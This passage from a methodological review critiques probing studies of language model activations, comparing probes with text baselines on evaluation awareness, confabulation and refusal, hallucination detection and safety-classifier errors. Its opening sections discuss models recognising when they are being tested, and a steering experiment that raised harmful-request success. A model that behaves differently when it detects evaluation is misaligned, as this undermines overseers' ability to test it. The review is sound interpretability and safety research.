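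Devbunova tested both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. She concludes that the probes shouldn't be used as general safety monitors. The result is also some evidence that the retrained probe hadn't learned a broad concept of testing, but it isn't decisive, because many of these prompts look like requests from a malicious user.

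The retrained probe does show that the standard probe failed because of its training data. A linear classifier on the same activations gave benchmark questions and their imitations different labels. The activations therefore contain something that distinguishes the two, and a probe will use it when format no longer predicts the label.

Nayan and colleagues tested probes on Devbunova's dataset in a way that rules out source recognition as an explanation for the results. They trained the probes on a separate set of contrasting prompts, with the four groups excluded from training. On ten Gemma models, the best layers scored between 0.63 and 0.75, and the average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. Devbunova's retrained probe did far better, with near-perfect classification, and the highest scores here again come from picking the best layer. The results are compatible with a modest signal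 that doesn't depend on format, but they don't demonstrate one.

### Rewrites that leave the question unchanged

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have a representation of evaluation that persists when the format changes. Their main evidence is a logistic regression on the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they trained on original SAD prompts and tested on altered versions of held-out prompts. They also asked Gemma to classify each version.

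| Version of the prompts | Accuracy of the model's answers | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.575 | 0.996 |
| With instructions to answer in a fixed format | 0.510 | 0.983 |
| With a statement that the AI is in a test | 0.427 | 0.991 |
| With the statement and a warning about retraining | 0.338 | 0.991 |

They conclude that the alterations destroy the model's answer but not its internal representation. But each alteration only adds the same fixed text before or after every prompt, which leaves the prompt itself unchanged, including any words that might give away its label.

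A word-count classifier would pass this test too. Its score for a prompt is $b + \sum_j w_j c_j$, where $c_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs and $w_j$ is the word's weight. If the added text contains word $j$ a further $d_j$ times, the new score is

$$b + \sum_j w_j c_j + \sum_j w_j d_j$$

The last sum is the same for every prompt, so all the scores shift equally without changing their order. With raw word counts, the AUROC doesn't change. The probe's high scores on the altered prompts therefore don't distinguish it from a classifier that counts words. Nayan and colleagues list classifiers based on surface features among their methods but give no scores for them.

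The comparison with the model's answers also mixes two measures. The answers are scored by accuracy, which depends on how readily the model says that a prompt is a test, while the probe is scored by AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks the prompts. After the researchers added the statement that the AI was in a test, the model's accuracy fell by 57 percentage points on deployment prompts and rose by 28 on test prompts. The model was answering "test" more often, which is reasonable given the statement, but its ranking of the prompts might have changed far less. Paraphrases of the questions would test the probe better, because they change the wording that a text classifier could use. Nayan and colleagues found that such paraphrases significantly lowered the accuracy of the answers in 13 of 36 models, but they list probe scores only for the added texts.

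Their steering experiments test more directly whether the model uses the direction. They added a contrastive evaluation direction to three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once. This lowered the model's AUROC for recognising evaluations in chat transcripts from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random vector of matching size left it at 0.685. Adding the evaluation direction also raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while the random vector lowered it by 2.5 points. When they steered in the opposite direction, though, the random vector lowered the AUROC almost as much as the evaluation direction did, to 0.608 compared with 0.601. The direction does seem to affect the model's behaviour, but a direction for benchmark format could have the same effects, since the model's answers about evaluation depend so much on format.

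## Predicting what the model itself will do

When a probe's label is the model's own behaviour, the text baseline measures how well the prompt alone predicts that behaviour. A reader cannot tell from the question "Who directed *Emilia Perez*?" whether a particular small model will answer correctly, refuse, or make up a name. Even so, prompts often predict much of a model's behaviour, because small models tend to refuse questions about recent events and get obscure facts wrong, and the wording of a question often indicates how recent or obscure its subject is.

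### Separating ignorance from recency

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a preprint by Vladimir Kazei, makes this comparison in unusual detail. It studies confabulation, where a model confidently gives a wrong answer instead of answering "I don't know". Kazei built ConfabQA, a benchmark of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema.

Kazei included obscure facts from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. These facts were probably in the training data, but a small model often gets them wrong. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the correct answer. Without such questions, the benchmark would contain only easy questions about older facts and questions about events after the cutoff. Nearly all the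 correct answers would then be about older facts, and a probe could predict correctness just by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

| Questions | Number | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong, so a question's age no longer determines whether it answers correctly. But Qwen refused only questions about events after the cutoff, so Kazei also compared refusals with wrong answers among the recent questions alone. Qwen graded its own answers against the reference answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search agreed with 87% of those grades.

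The probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. Kazei reduced each activation to 16 coordinates with principal component analysis, fitted a logistic regression at every layer, and reported the accuracy at the best one. He compared it with four text baselines:

- TF-IDF on the question's words and word pairs
- eight simple features, such as the question's length and the year it mentions
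- the same features plus the question's domain, such as cinema
- the same features plus the domain and the category, that is, whether the question is well-known, obscure or recent

The category is the annotator's estimate of how hard the question will be. It adds some knowledge of the world to the last baseline, because word counts don't show that few people remember who won an Oscar in 1968. Kazei measured each gain against whichever of the four baselines did best.

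### Refusals are easier to predict than errors

These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with gains in percentage points:

| What the probe predicts | Majority baseline | Best text baseline | Probe | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, recent questions only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
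| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

For questions from before the cutoff, the correctness probe beat the text baseline by only 3 points, so its 32-point lead over the majority baseline is not strong evidence that Qwen represents whether its answers are correct. All three of the correctness probe's gains over the text baseline are within the variation between test folds. When Kazei repeated the comparison on 30 random subsamples with equal classes, the gain for all questions was a little larger, at 4.3 points, but the gains for older and obscure questions remained consistent with zero.

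On refusals, the gain was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's gain is within the variation between folds, and there was little room for a larger one because TF-IDF already reached 93.6%. Llama refused so many of the questions it couldn't answer that always guessing "refusal" was right 91.9% of the time.

Kazei attributes the difference between refusals and errors to where the information comes from. The model computes the decision to refuse, so its late activations must contain that decision in some form. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may not represent correctness at all.

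The refusal gain still supports only a modest claim about Qwen. Its refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe was therefore detecting the opening that the model was about to write, much as Mendi and Bent's probe detected a decision just before the model output it. Kazei describes the signal as a commitment to the opening rather than general self-knowledge.

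The benchmark's questions come from templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?", so near-duplicates can appear in both training and test data. Kazei argues that this helps the text baselines at least as much as the probe, but did not test this by keeping each template in one fold. An automated audit of the 400 post-cutoff questions that had no verified answers flagged 22 as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise. Such errors can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, but they don't affect which answers count as refusals, so the refusal results are more reliable.

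### Why Llama's gains are larger

The correctness probe did much better on Llama when Kazei used two existing datasets: PopQA, which has template questions about people and things of varying popularity, and TriviaQA, which has trivia questions. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the probe's gain over text for Llama was 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects that Llama's later training is the cause, since it included training the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly.

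The "incorrect" answers included refusals. Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, while Qwen refused fewer than 2%, so Llama's probe might have been predicting refusals. To test this, Kazei removed the refusals and trained new classifiers on the remaining answers.

| Dataset and model | Questions per class | Best text baseline | Probe | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 355 | 75.9% | 79.2% | +3.3 |
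| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 102 | 61.6% | 82.4% | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 400 | 60.0% | 69.4% | +9.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 179 | 56.5% | 74.2% | +17.7 |

Most of Llama's gain remained, so its probes do more than predict refusals. Kazei concludes that Llama's activations contain much more information about correctness than Qwen's. But on PopQA, the two probes differ by only 3 points, while the text baselines differ by 14. Llama's gain is larger mainly because its errors are harder to predict from the question. Some of that difficulty may come from having less training data, since Llama's text classifier had 204 questions and Qwen's had 710, and Lee and Kondor's results showed how much TF-IDF improves with more labels. Sample size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Qwen3-4B comparison used about as few questions as Llama's and its gain was still small.

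Llama's activations do make some information accessible that the wording of the question doesn't. This may be information about whether the model recalls anything about the subject, which is related to whether its answer is right but isn't the same. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect this kind of recall. Detectors that use these states did much worse on wrong answers that come from learned associations with the subject, with an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.69 for Llama. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would be such an error. Another language model might also recognise that a subject is obscure, so beating a word-count baseline doesn't establish that Llama's activations hold privileged information.

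Kazei also trained a correctness probe on each of the three datasets and applied it unchanged to the other two. Llama's probes beat the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common class, by an average of 18.9 points within the same dataset and 15.2 points on a new one, so they kept 81% of their advantage. Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than this baseline on average on new datasets. Kazei takes Llama's result as evidence of a general correctness signal.

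But the transfer test included refusals again. On ConfabQA, Llama gave 240 correct answers, about 500 refusals and only about 44 wrong answers. A probe that detected only upcoming refusals, and labelled all other questions "correct", would be right about 94% of the time. The probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA scored 94.0% and 93.8% on ConfabQA, so they could have been detecting only refusals. A text classifier trained on ConfabQA itself reached 91.8%. Repeating the transfer test without refusals, and reporting how well TF-IDF transfers, would show whether Llama has a general signal for correctness.

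### Steering and its text control

To test whether Qwen uses the refusal direction, Kazei added a multiple of it to the activation at the last prompt token, after the model's final layer. He did this once, before the model generated its first word, and did not intervene in the rest of the response. The test used 30 recent questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and 30 that it had refused. The table gives the size of each push relative to the typical length of an activation vector, with negative values for pushes away from refusal.

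| Size of push | Wrong answers that now open like a refusal | Wrong answers that become refusals | Refusals that remain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0% | 10% | 17% |
| −0.3 | 3% | 0% | 40% |
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| +0.3 | 50% | 13% | 100% |
| +0.9 | 97% | 30% | 100% |
| +1.8 | 100% | 30% | 100% |

A push of 0.9 made almost every answer open like a refusal, but fewer than a third of the answers became refusals. For example, when Kazei asked who directed *Emilia Perez*, Qwen originally named Luis Llosa. After the push, its answer opened with "As of 2024" but still named a wrong director, Miguel Ángel Martínez. The correct answer is Jacques Audiard.

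Random directions of the same length produced refusals for at most 13% of the questions, so the effect depends on the direction. As another control, Kazei left the activations alone and forced the model to begin its answer with "As". This produced refusals for 11 of the 30 questions (37%), compared with 9 (30%) for the push. Forcing "No" produced refusals for 27%. These samples are too small to show that the rates are equal, since the 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 30 runs from about 15% to 49%.

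The model's architecture provides stronger evidence than the counts do. When a language model writes a later token, it attends to the vectors that enter each layer at earlier positions. It uses the final layer's output only to choose the next token. A push on that output can therefore affect the rest of the answer only by changing the first token. Kazei always used the model's most probable token, so if the push and the forced opening both produce "As", the rest of the answer must be the same. The difference between 30% and 37% must come from questions where the push produced another opening, such as "There".

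Forcing the opening is a text baseline for an intervention because it tests whether changing the text has the same effect as changing the activations. The analogue of the gain over text is the effect of steering minus the effect of the best matching text edit. On Qwen, this is 30% minus 37%, so steering added nothing to the refusal rate beyond what the text edit achieved. Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that a sentence in the prompt restored far more of a model's lost accuracy than steering did.

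Kazei's other directions fit this explanation. He optimised one vector only to make refusal openings more probable. It was about 77° from the probe's direction, yet it also turned 30% of the wrong answers into refusals. Another probe, trained on the activations before their final rescaling, classified refusals nearly as well as the original (88.9% accuracy). But pushing along its direction changed the first word to a refusal opening for only 41% of the wrong answers, compared with 92% for the original. How well a direction classifies refusals is therefore a poor guide to how it affects the model.

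Kazei's experiment on Gemma is more informative about the direction itself, because he intervened at layer 19. Later layers process that change and later tokens can attend to the result, so the push could affect more than the first word. A push of about 0.3 turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, and a push of about 0.9 turned 40%, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Kazei reports a forced-opening control only for Qwen, but it would be more useful on Gemma, where the architecture doesn't determine the result in advance.

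### What steering can add to a tie

When a probe and a text classifier tie, steering along the probe's direction can give separate evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. If this changes the behaviour more than steering along random directions of equal length does, the output depends on the probe's direction. A push of only −0.3, away from refusal, stopped 60% of Qwen's refusals, which suggests that its ordinary refusals depend on this component of the activation and that the direction isn't just an artificial way to produce them.

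These effects don't show what the direction represents. A direction for the word "As" and a direction for "I don't know this fact" could both cause refusals. A text control helps separate them, since a direction that represents missing knowledge should change the answer in ways that forcing the answer's opening words doesn't. Steering also can't establish that the direction carries privileged information, because an outside reader might predict every refusal from the question alone, even if the model uses the direction to produce it.

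Failed steering is also hard to interpret. When Kazei pushed Qwen's activations along the correctness direction, large pushes either way left 80–83% of 30 originally correct answers correct and corrected 17% of 30 originally wrong ones. The effect depended on the size of the push, not on whether it pointed towards "correct". The model may not use this direction, but steering could also fail because, unlike a refusal, which requires only a suitable opening, a correct answer requires a specific fact, and a push along a single direction can't supply a different missing name for every question.

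### A decision that forms during written reasoning

In Mendi and Bent's study of when an assistant should speak in a group conversation, the probe barely outperformed the text baseline before the model reasoned, but it predicted the model's decision almost perfectly afterwards. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68, close to the text baseline's 0.631, and it rose only at the end.

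The text baseline saw only the conversation, so the probe's large gain over it at the end doesn't come from a fair comparison. This matters less at the earlier points, where the probe did no better than the baseline even though the activations reflected more text. The probe therefore gives no sign that the model had decided early and was only justifying its decision.

The probe's small gain over the text baseline before the reasoning also depends on the choice of examples. Most cases where the assistant should speak came from constructed scenarios, while many where it should stay silent came from ordinary dialogue. A probe could tell these sources apart without detecting a decision. Mendi and Bent therefore compared examples within each type of scenario, which brought the probe's score close to the text baseline. A modest gain remained on complete conversations, so the lack of an early decision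 may be specific to the short excerpts they used in most tests.

Mendi and Bent also used a text control when they tested whether the reasoning affects the decision. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Disrupting the format was enough to push the model towards its behaviour without reasoning, which is to speak almost every time. The changes caused by cutting the reasoning short are therefore weak evidence that the model relies on its content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, which is better evidence that the content matters, though they describe the effect as modest.

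### Detecting hallucinations from the type of task

Some text baselines need only one fact about the prompt, such as which task it sets. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) examines detectors that use a model's internal states to find hallucinations, meaning answers with false or unsupported content. In the RAGTruth benchmark, human annotators marked the hallucinations in models' answers on three tasks. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into text, 52% when answering questions, and 46% when summarising.

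The researchers wrote a rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer correct. It ignores both the activations and the answer. They compared its results with published results for three detectors, one of them in two versions.

| Method | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Rule based on the type of task | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier on activations | 0.704 |
| SEP, a probe for the model's uncertainty | 0.714 |
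| ReDeEP, applied to tokens | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, applied to longer chunks | 0.746 |

ReDeEP combines measures of how much the model attends to the supplied documents and how much it relies on its stored knowledge. In Dubanowska and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's token version scored 0.732 on all tasks combined, but 0.395 on data-to-text writing, 0.636 on question answering and 0.577 on summarising.

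An invented example shows how the combined score can exceed the score on every task. Suppose a model writes 100 data-to-text answers, 90 of them with hallucinations, and 100 summaries, 30 of them with hallucinations. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer catches 90 of the 120 hallucinations, or 75%, and wrongly flags 10 of the 80 sound answers, or 12.5%. For a rule that gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is

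$$\frac{1 + 0.75 - 0.125}{2} = 0.8125$$

Within either task, the rule gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The type of task is easy to detect from the activations. A linear probe recognised the data-to-text prompts with an AUROC of 1.0; these prompts contain JSON, a structured data format with many brackets and quotation marks. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that most of the detectors' performance on the combined data comes from the correlation with task type. Their logistic regression on activations scored 0.795 on the combined data and 0.638 to 0.690 on the separate tasks. It therefore used some information other than the type of task, but the researchers didn't test whether a text classifier could do as well within each task. The same kind of probe scored only 0.514 on SQuAD, a different question-answering dataset.

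*PARALLAX* (2026) describes another shortcut in HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark that places correct and hallucinated answers in the same prompt. Differences in wording can then reveal the label even if they are unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

### Correcting a safety classifier's errors

A text baseline can also fall well short of a probe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) found this when predicting the errors of safety classifiers, which are language models trained to label a prompt and its response as safe or unsafe. An operator's policy may differ from the one the classifier learned, so Sandoval and Topcu trained probes on the classifier's activations to predict when its verdict would conflict with the operator's policy. They used one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, and reversed any verdict that was more likely wrong than right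 according to the probe.

Sandoval and Topcu tested three safety classifiers on two datasets and measured the share of missed unsafe texts that each method caught. The probes caught between 29.1% and 80.6%, depending on the classifier and dataset. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same labels, using words, word pairs and runs of characters, caught between 6.6% and 55.8%, and was at least 21.6 percentage points behind the probe in every case. A baseline that used only the safety classifier's own confidence score caught between 3.1% and 69.9%, also less than the probe in all six cases. The safety classifiers had confidently labeled many of the missed texts "safe".

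The comparison with text somewhat favours the probe, because Sandoval and Topcu tuned the penalty on large weights for the probes but kept a default setting for TF-IDF. The measure also depends on a threshold. If 5% of the texts that a classifier passes are unsafe, a text needs evidence of 19 to 1 before it is more likely unsafe than safe. A text classifier may rank the unsafe texts fairly well and still reach that level for few of them. An AUROC for both methods would show whether the text classifier ranks texts poorly or is just not certain enough. Still, the gap is more than 20 points in all six cases, which is good evidence that harmful content is easier to detect from the activations than from these word and character counts.

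Among texts that the safety classifier has labelled safe, an error is a text that is unsafe under the operator's policy. Once the verdict is known, predicting the classifier's error is therefore the same task as classifying the text, so the probe result isn't evidence that the classifier represents its own errors. Sandoval and Topcu themselves write that the probe "recovers no new information about the input". As in McKenzie and colleagues' study, a language model produced the labels from the texts alone.

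## Baselines taken from other networks

Kazei's probe for Llama beat word counts by about 20 points on PopQA, but a gain like this may show only that some network extracted the prompt's meaning. Researchers can check this by training the same kind of probe on activations from a different source. Activations from the model's own embedding layer carry the meanings of single words, those from an untrained copy of the model reflect the architecture without any learning, and those from another trained model carry whatever a competent reader can get from the text.

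### The embedding layer

Suppose a text has $n$ tokens, word $j$ occurs $c_j$ times, and its embedding, which is the same in every context, is $e_j$. A linear probe on the average embedding gives the text the score

$$b + w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_j c_j e_j = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j c_j\,(w \cdot e_j)$$

This is a word-count classifier in which word $j$ has the weight $w \cdot e_j$. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so they get similar weights even if some of them never occurred in the training data. The classifier still ignores word order.

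*From Encoding to Generation*, the study of ten emotions, includes this baseline. It used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 per emotion, and trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations, averaged over all the tokens of a description. On held-out descriptions, the probe on the embedding layer scored 54.5% and TF-IDF scored 54.6%, so information about which words are similar didn't help on this dataset. The probe on layer 11 scored 63.6%, and the improvement therefore came from the layers in between, where the model combines words. Even when trained on 80 descriptions per emotion instead of 320, the layer-11 probe scored 58.7%, higher than TF-IDF trained on all 320.

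The descriptions suggest that combining words helps identify emotions that no single word names. For example, "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" is labeled "angry". The probe separated "devastated" from "sad" with 75.5% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for TF-IDF. For "afraid" and "terrified", the probe reached 60.3% and TF-IDF 61.4%. A human reader might not do much better on that pair, since one of the "terrified" descriptions mentions only a tornado that came through the area last week. These results support the claim that the model computes something about the situation from the whole sentence. The study didn't test a sentence encoder or another language model, so the results don't show whether this is specific to this model.

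The embedding baseline requires averaging over tokens. Many probes read only the last token of the prompt, which is often the same formatting token in every example. Its embedding is then identical for every prompt, so a probe trained on it can do no better than chance.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which language models appeared to monitor their own activations. The original researchers had chosen a direction in a model's activation space, such as the first principal component, and split sentences into two groups by their position along it. They put labelled examples into the prompt and asked the model to assign new sentences to a group. The model did better than chance, which they took as a sign that it had access to its internal state. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on average embeddings of the same kind of sentences,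 with as many training examples as the model had in its prompt. The probes were usually at least as accurate as the model, so the task doesn't require access to the later layers.

Singh and colleagues found much the same in a second experiment, on whether a model favours its stored knowledge or a contradicting claim in the prompt. Probes that received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", generally predicted the labels about as well as the models did. That comparison is less even, because they gave the probes 450 training examples, while the models had 30.

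Singh and colleagues propose that evidence of introspection should use labels that have low mutual information with the input and high mutual information with the activations. For a fixed model, the data-processing inequality rules out such labels. The requirement makes sense if it refers to usable information, or to an observer who doesn't know the model's weights. The label must then be easy to read from the activations and hard to predict from the text.

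### An untrained copy

A network with random weights also combines words, since its attention layers mix the tokens in arbitrary proportions and its feed-forward layers compute arbitrary functions of the result. The uniqueness proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers random initial weights, so an untrained network almost certainly gives every prompt its own activation too. A linear classifier may extract a good deal of information from such activations, as Alain and Bengio saw with handwritten digits. If a probe does equally well on the untrained copy, its score on the trained model isn't evidence that the model learned anything.

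A well-known early example is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which tests whether the activations of a network that learned to predict legal Othello moves represent the board. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the network has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and was not given the rules. After training on synthetic games, the network ranked an illegal move highest 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A version trained on championship games did so 5.17% of the time.

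Those figures show that training taught the network to play legally, but a claim that it represents the board also requires comparing probes on the trained and untrained networks. Each move names the square where a player puts a disc, so a list of moves already reveals which squares are occupied, and an untrained network could easily preserve that information. Disc colours are harder to recover because they change during the game, so a probe that reads them much better from the trained network than from the untrained one is better evidence that the network represents the board.

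The gap between probe scores on trained and untrained networks varies widely across fields. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained molecule-design network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate good molecules, but these probes couldn't detect the change. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports probes that stayed within 0.008 of chance accuracy on an untrained transformer, so the probes' success on the trained network depended on what it had learned. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports an intermediate result for language models. A search for interpretable features gave scores of 0.76 to 0.84 on trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on random copies, with 0.5 as chance. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between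 input embeddings that survive the random layers.

One untrained copy isn't enough, because its score depends on its random weights. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for brain recordings, the scores of two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. A gain of 0.02 over a single copy could therefore be due to chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used 100 random versions of BERT, which gives a distribution to compare the trained model with. In another experiment, it randomised only the transformer layers and kept the trained embeddings. This baseline accounts for both word meanings and architecture, so any gain the trained model shows over it must come from the trained layers.

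An untrained copy of the model is a fairly weak baseline for a claim that the model represents harm or honesty. Understanding a sentence takes training, so almost any trained language model should beat its untrained copy, whether or not it represents the concept. The comparison is nearly irrelevant to claims about privileged information, because it doesn't involve an outside reader who understands the text.

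### Another model reading the same question

Ashuach and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B answer questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K). To predict whether Llama would be right, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's own activations and others on Qwen's and Gemma's activations for the same questions. All of these probes used the same labels, which recorded whether Llama answered correctly. Another probe used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns text into vectors and doesn't answer questions.

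The probes were logistic regressions on activations at the last token of the question, before any answer. The researchers probed every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over those layers, so the main results don't depend on picking the best one. They then subtracted the best outside probe's score from the score of the model's own probe. The figures below come from a version of the analysis that adds the larger Qwen3-32B as a model to predict and as a source of outside probes.

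On factual questions in the full test sets, probes on Llama's and Qwen2.5's own activations had almost no advantage over outside probes, with differences between −0.012 and +0.002. Gemma's advantage was about 0.02. But in the comparison of the three smaller models, Gemma's activations were also the best outside source in seven of nine factual cases, so they may contain more information about questions in general. In mathematics, the outside probes did at least as well as probes on the models' own activations.

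Ashuach and colleagues suspected that privileged information is hard to detect on these sets, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Gemma's activations reveal whether Gemma can recall a fact, they also predict fairly well whether Llama can. A probe on Gemma's activations might therefore predict Llama's correctness as well as a probe on Llama's own activations, by using Gemma's privileged information about itself.

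To remove this help, the researchers tested the same trained probes only on questions where the two models disagreed. The table shows the AUROC of each model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe on these questions.

| Model to predict | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
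| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

In the original comparison of the three smaller models, all nine advantages of the models' own probes on factual tasks were statistically significant. On GSM1K, the outside probes were often better than the models' own, though each pair of smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues take the factual advantages as evidence of privileged information.

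They describe the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe covers about 5% of the distance between the best outside score and a perfect score of 1. Gemma's advantage of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that distance, so the distance is 0.50. The best outside probe must then have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The same calculation for the other factual results on the three smaller models puts the outside probes between about 0.48 and 0.56, and the models' own between 0.50 and 0.57. Even a probe with access to the model's own activations could therefore barely predict which of two disagreeing models would be right.

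In another control, they reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses…", and trained probes on the model's activations for that text. These probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, 54% on Mintaka, and none on GSM1K. Familiarity with the subject apparently accounts for much of what probes detect about factual answers, while success on GSM1K depends on the structure of the problem.

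### Why disagreement can create an advantage

Testing a probe only on disagreements means that the outside model is right on exactly the questions that the target model, whose answers the probe predicts, gets wrong. A probe that has learned to treat the outside model's success as a sign of the target model's success will therefore make wrong predictions on these questions.

In an extreme hypothetical case, a target model and an outside model each answer half the questions correctly and agree on 80% of them. The outside model's activations perfectly predict whether it will answer correctly, but the target's activations contain no information about whether the target will.

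| AUROC for predicting the target | All questions | Where the models agree | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside probe | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Target's own probe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Apparent advantage of the target's own probe | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The large advantage for the target's own activations in the last column comes entirely from the outside probe's mistakes. The activations contain no usable information about the target's success.

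Ashuach and colleagues knew about the reversed labels, so they didn't train probes on the disagreements alone, where an outside probe could have learned the reversed relationship. But an outside probe trained on all questions learns the ordinary relationship, which fails on the test questions. The real outside probes scored about 0.5 rather than 0, so any such effect was much weaker than in the example. Even a weak effect, however, could produce a difference of 0.02 or 0.03.

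The embedding model could have resolved this question because it doesn't answer questions, so it has no correct or incorrect answers of its own to confuse with the target's. But Ashuach and colleagues report its results only for the full test sets, where the target models' own activations had a small advantage over it on factual questions and none in mathematics. Reversed labels can't explain that small advantage, but the embedding model's weaker knowledge of the world might, especially since the advantage mostly disappeared when the comparison was with other language models.

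In their appendix, they respond to a different objection, that questions near the limit of a model's knowledge might have unusual activations. They argue that this would hurt all the probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost much more. But reversed labels would also hurt the outside probes more, so this argument doesn't rule them out. The pattern across layers doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. The factual advantage is close to zero in early layers and starts to grow at about layer 10 to 15, which fits a model retrieving facts as it processes the question. But the outside probes' mistakes would also grow in later layers if the outside model's retrieval becomes easier to read there.

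The difficulty weakens the result but does not overturn it. An outside probe can only make this mistake if its model's activations reveal something specific to that model's success. That would be a sign of privileged information in the outside model, though not necessarily in the target. The size of the advantage is therefore a poor measure of what the target's activations hold. A better test would give equal weight, in both training and testing, to four groups of questions: those both models get right, those both get wrong, those only the target gets right, and those only the outside model gets right. The outside model's success would then carry no information about the target's, so relying on it would not improve the outside probe's predictions.

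### Predicting success from the outside

Outside predictors can do surprisingly well. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. On six datasets, it reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 from the question alone. This is possible partly because models are better at some subjects than others, and partly because questions with two possible answers are easier to get right by guessing.

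Seo and colleagues treat the encoder's score as the question's contribution to the probe's score and attribute the rest to the model's self-awareness. In the stricter versions of the datasets below, training and test questions come from different domains.

| Dataset | Sentence encoder | Probe on Llama-3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.061 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
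| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Both classifiers did much worse on new domains, so a large part of their original scores depended on the kind of question. But the difference between them doubled on ParaRel and shrank by more than half on Explain, which requires longer answers. Crediting all of this difference to self-awareness would also be too generous. The researchers chose a small encoder because it knows few facts, so the difference includes anything a better-informed reader could have worked out.

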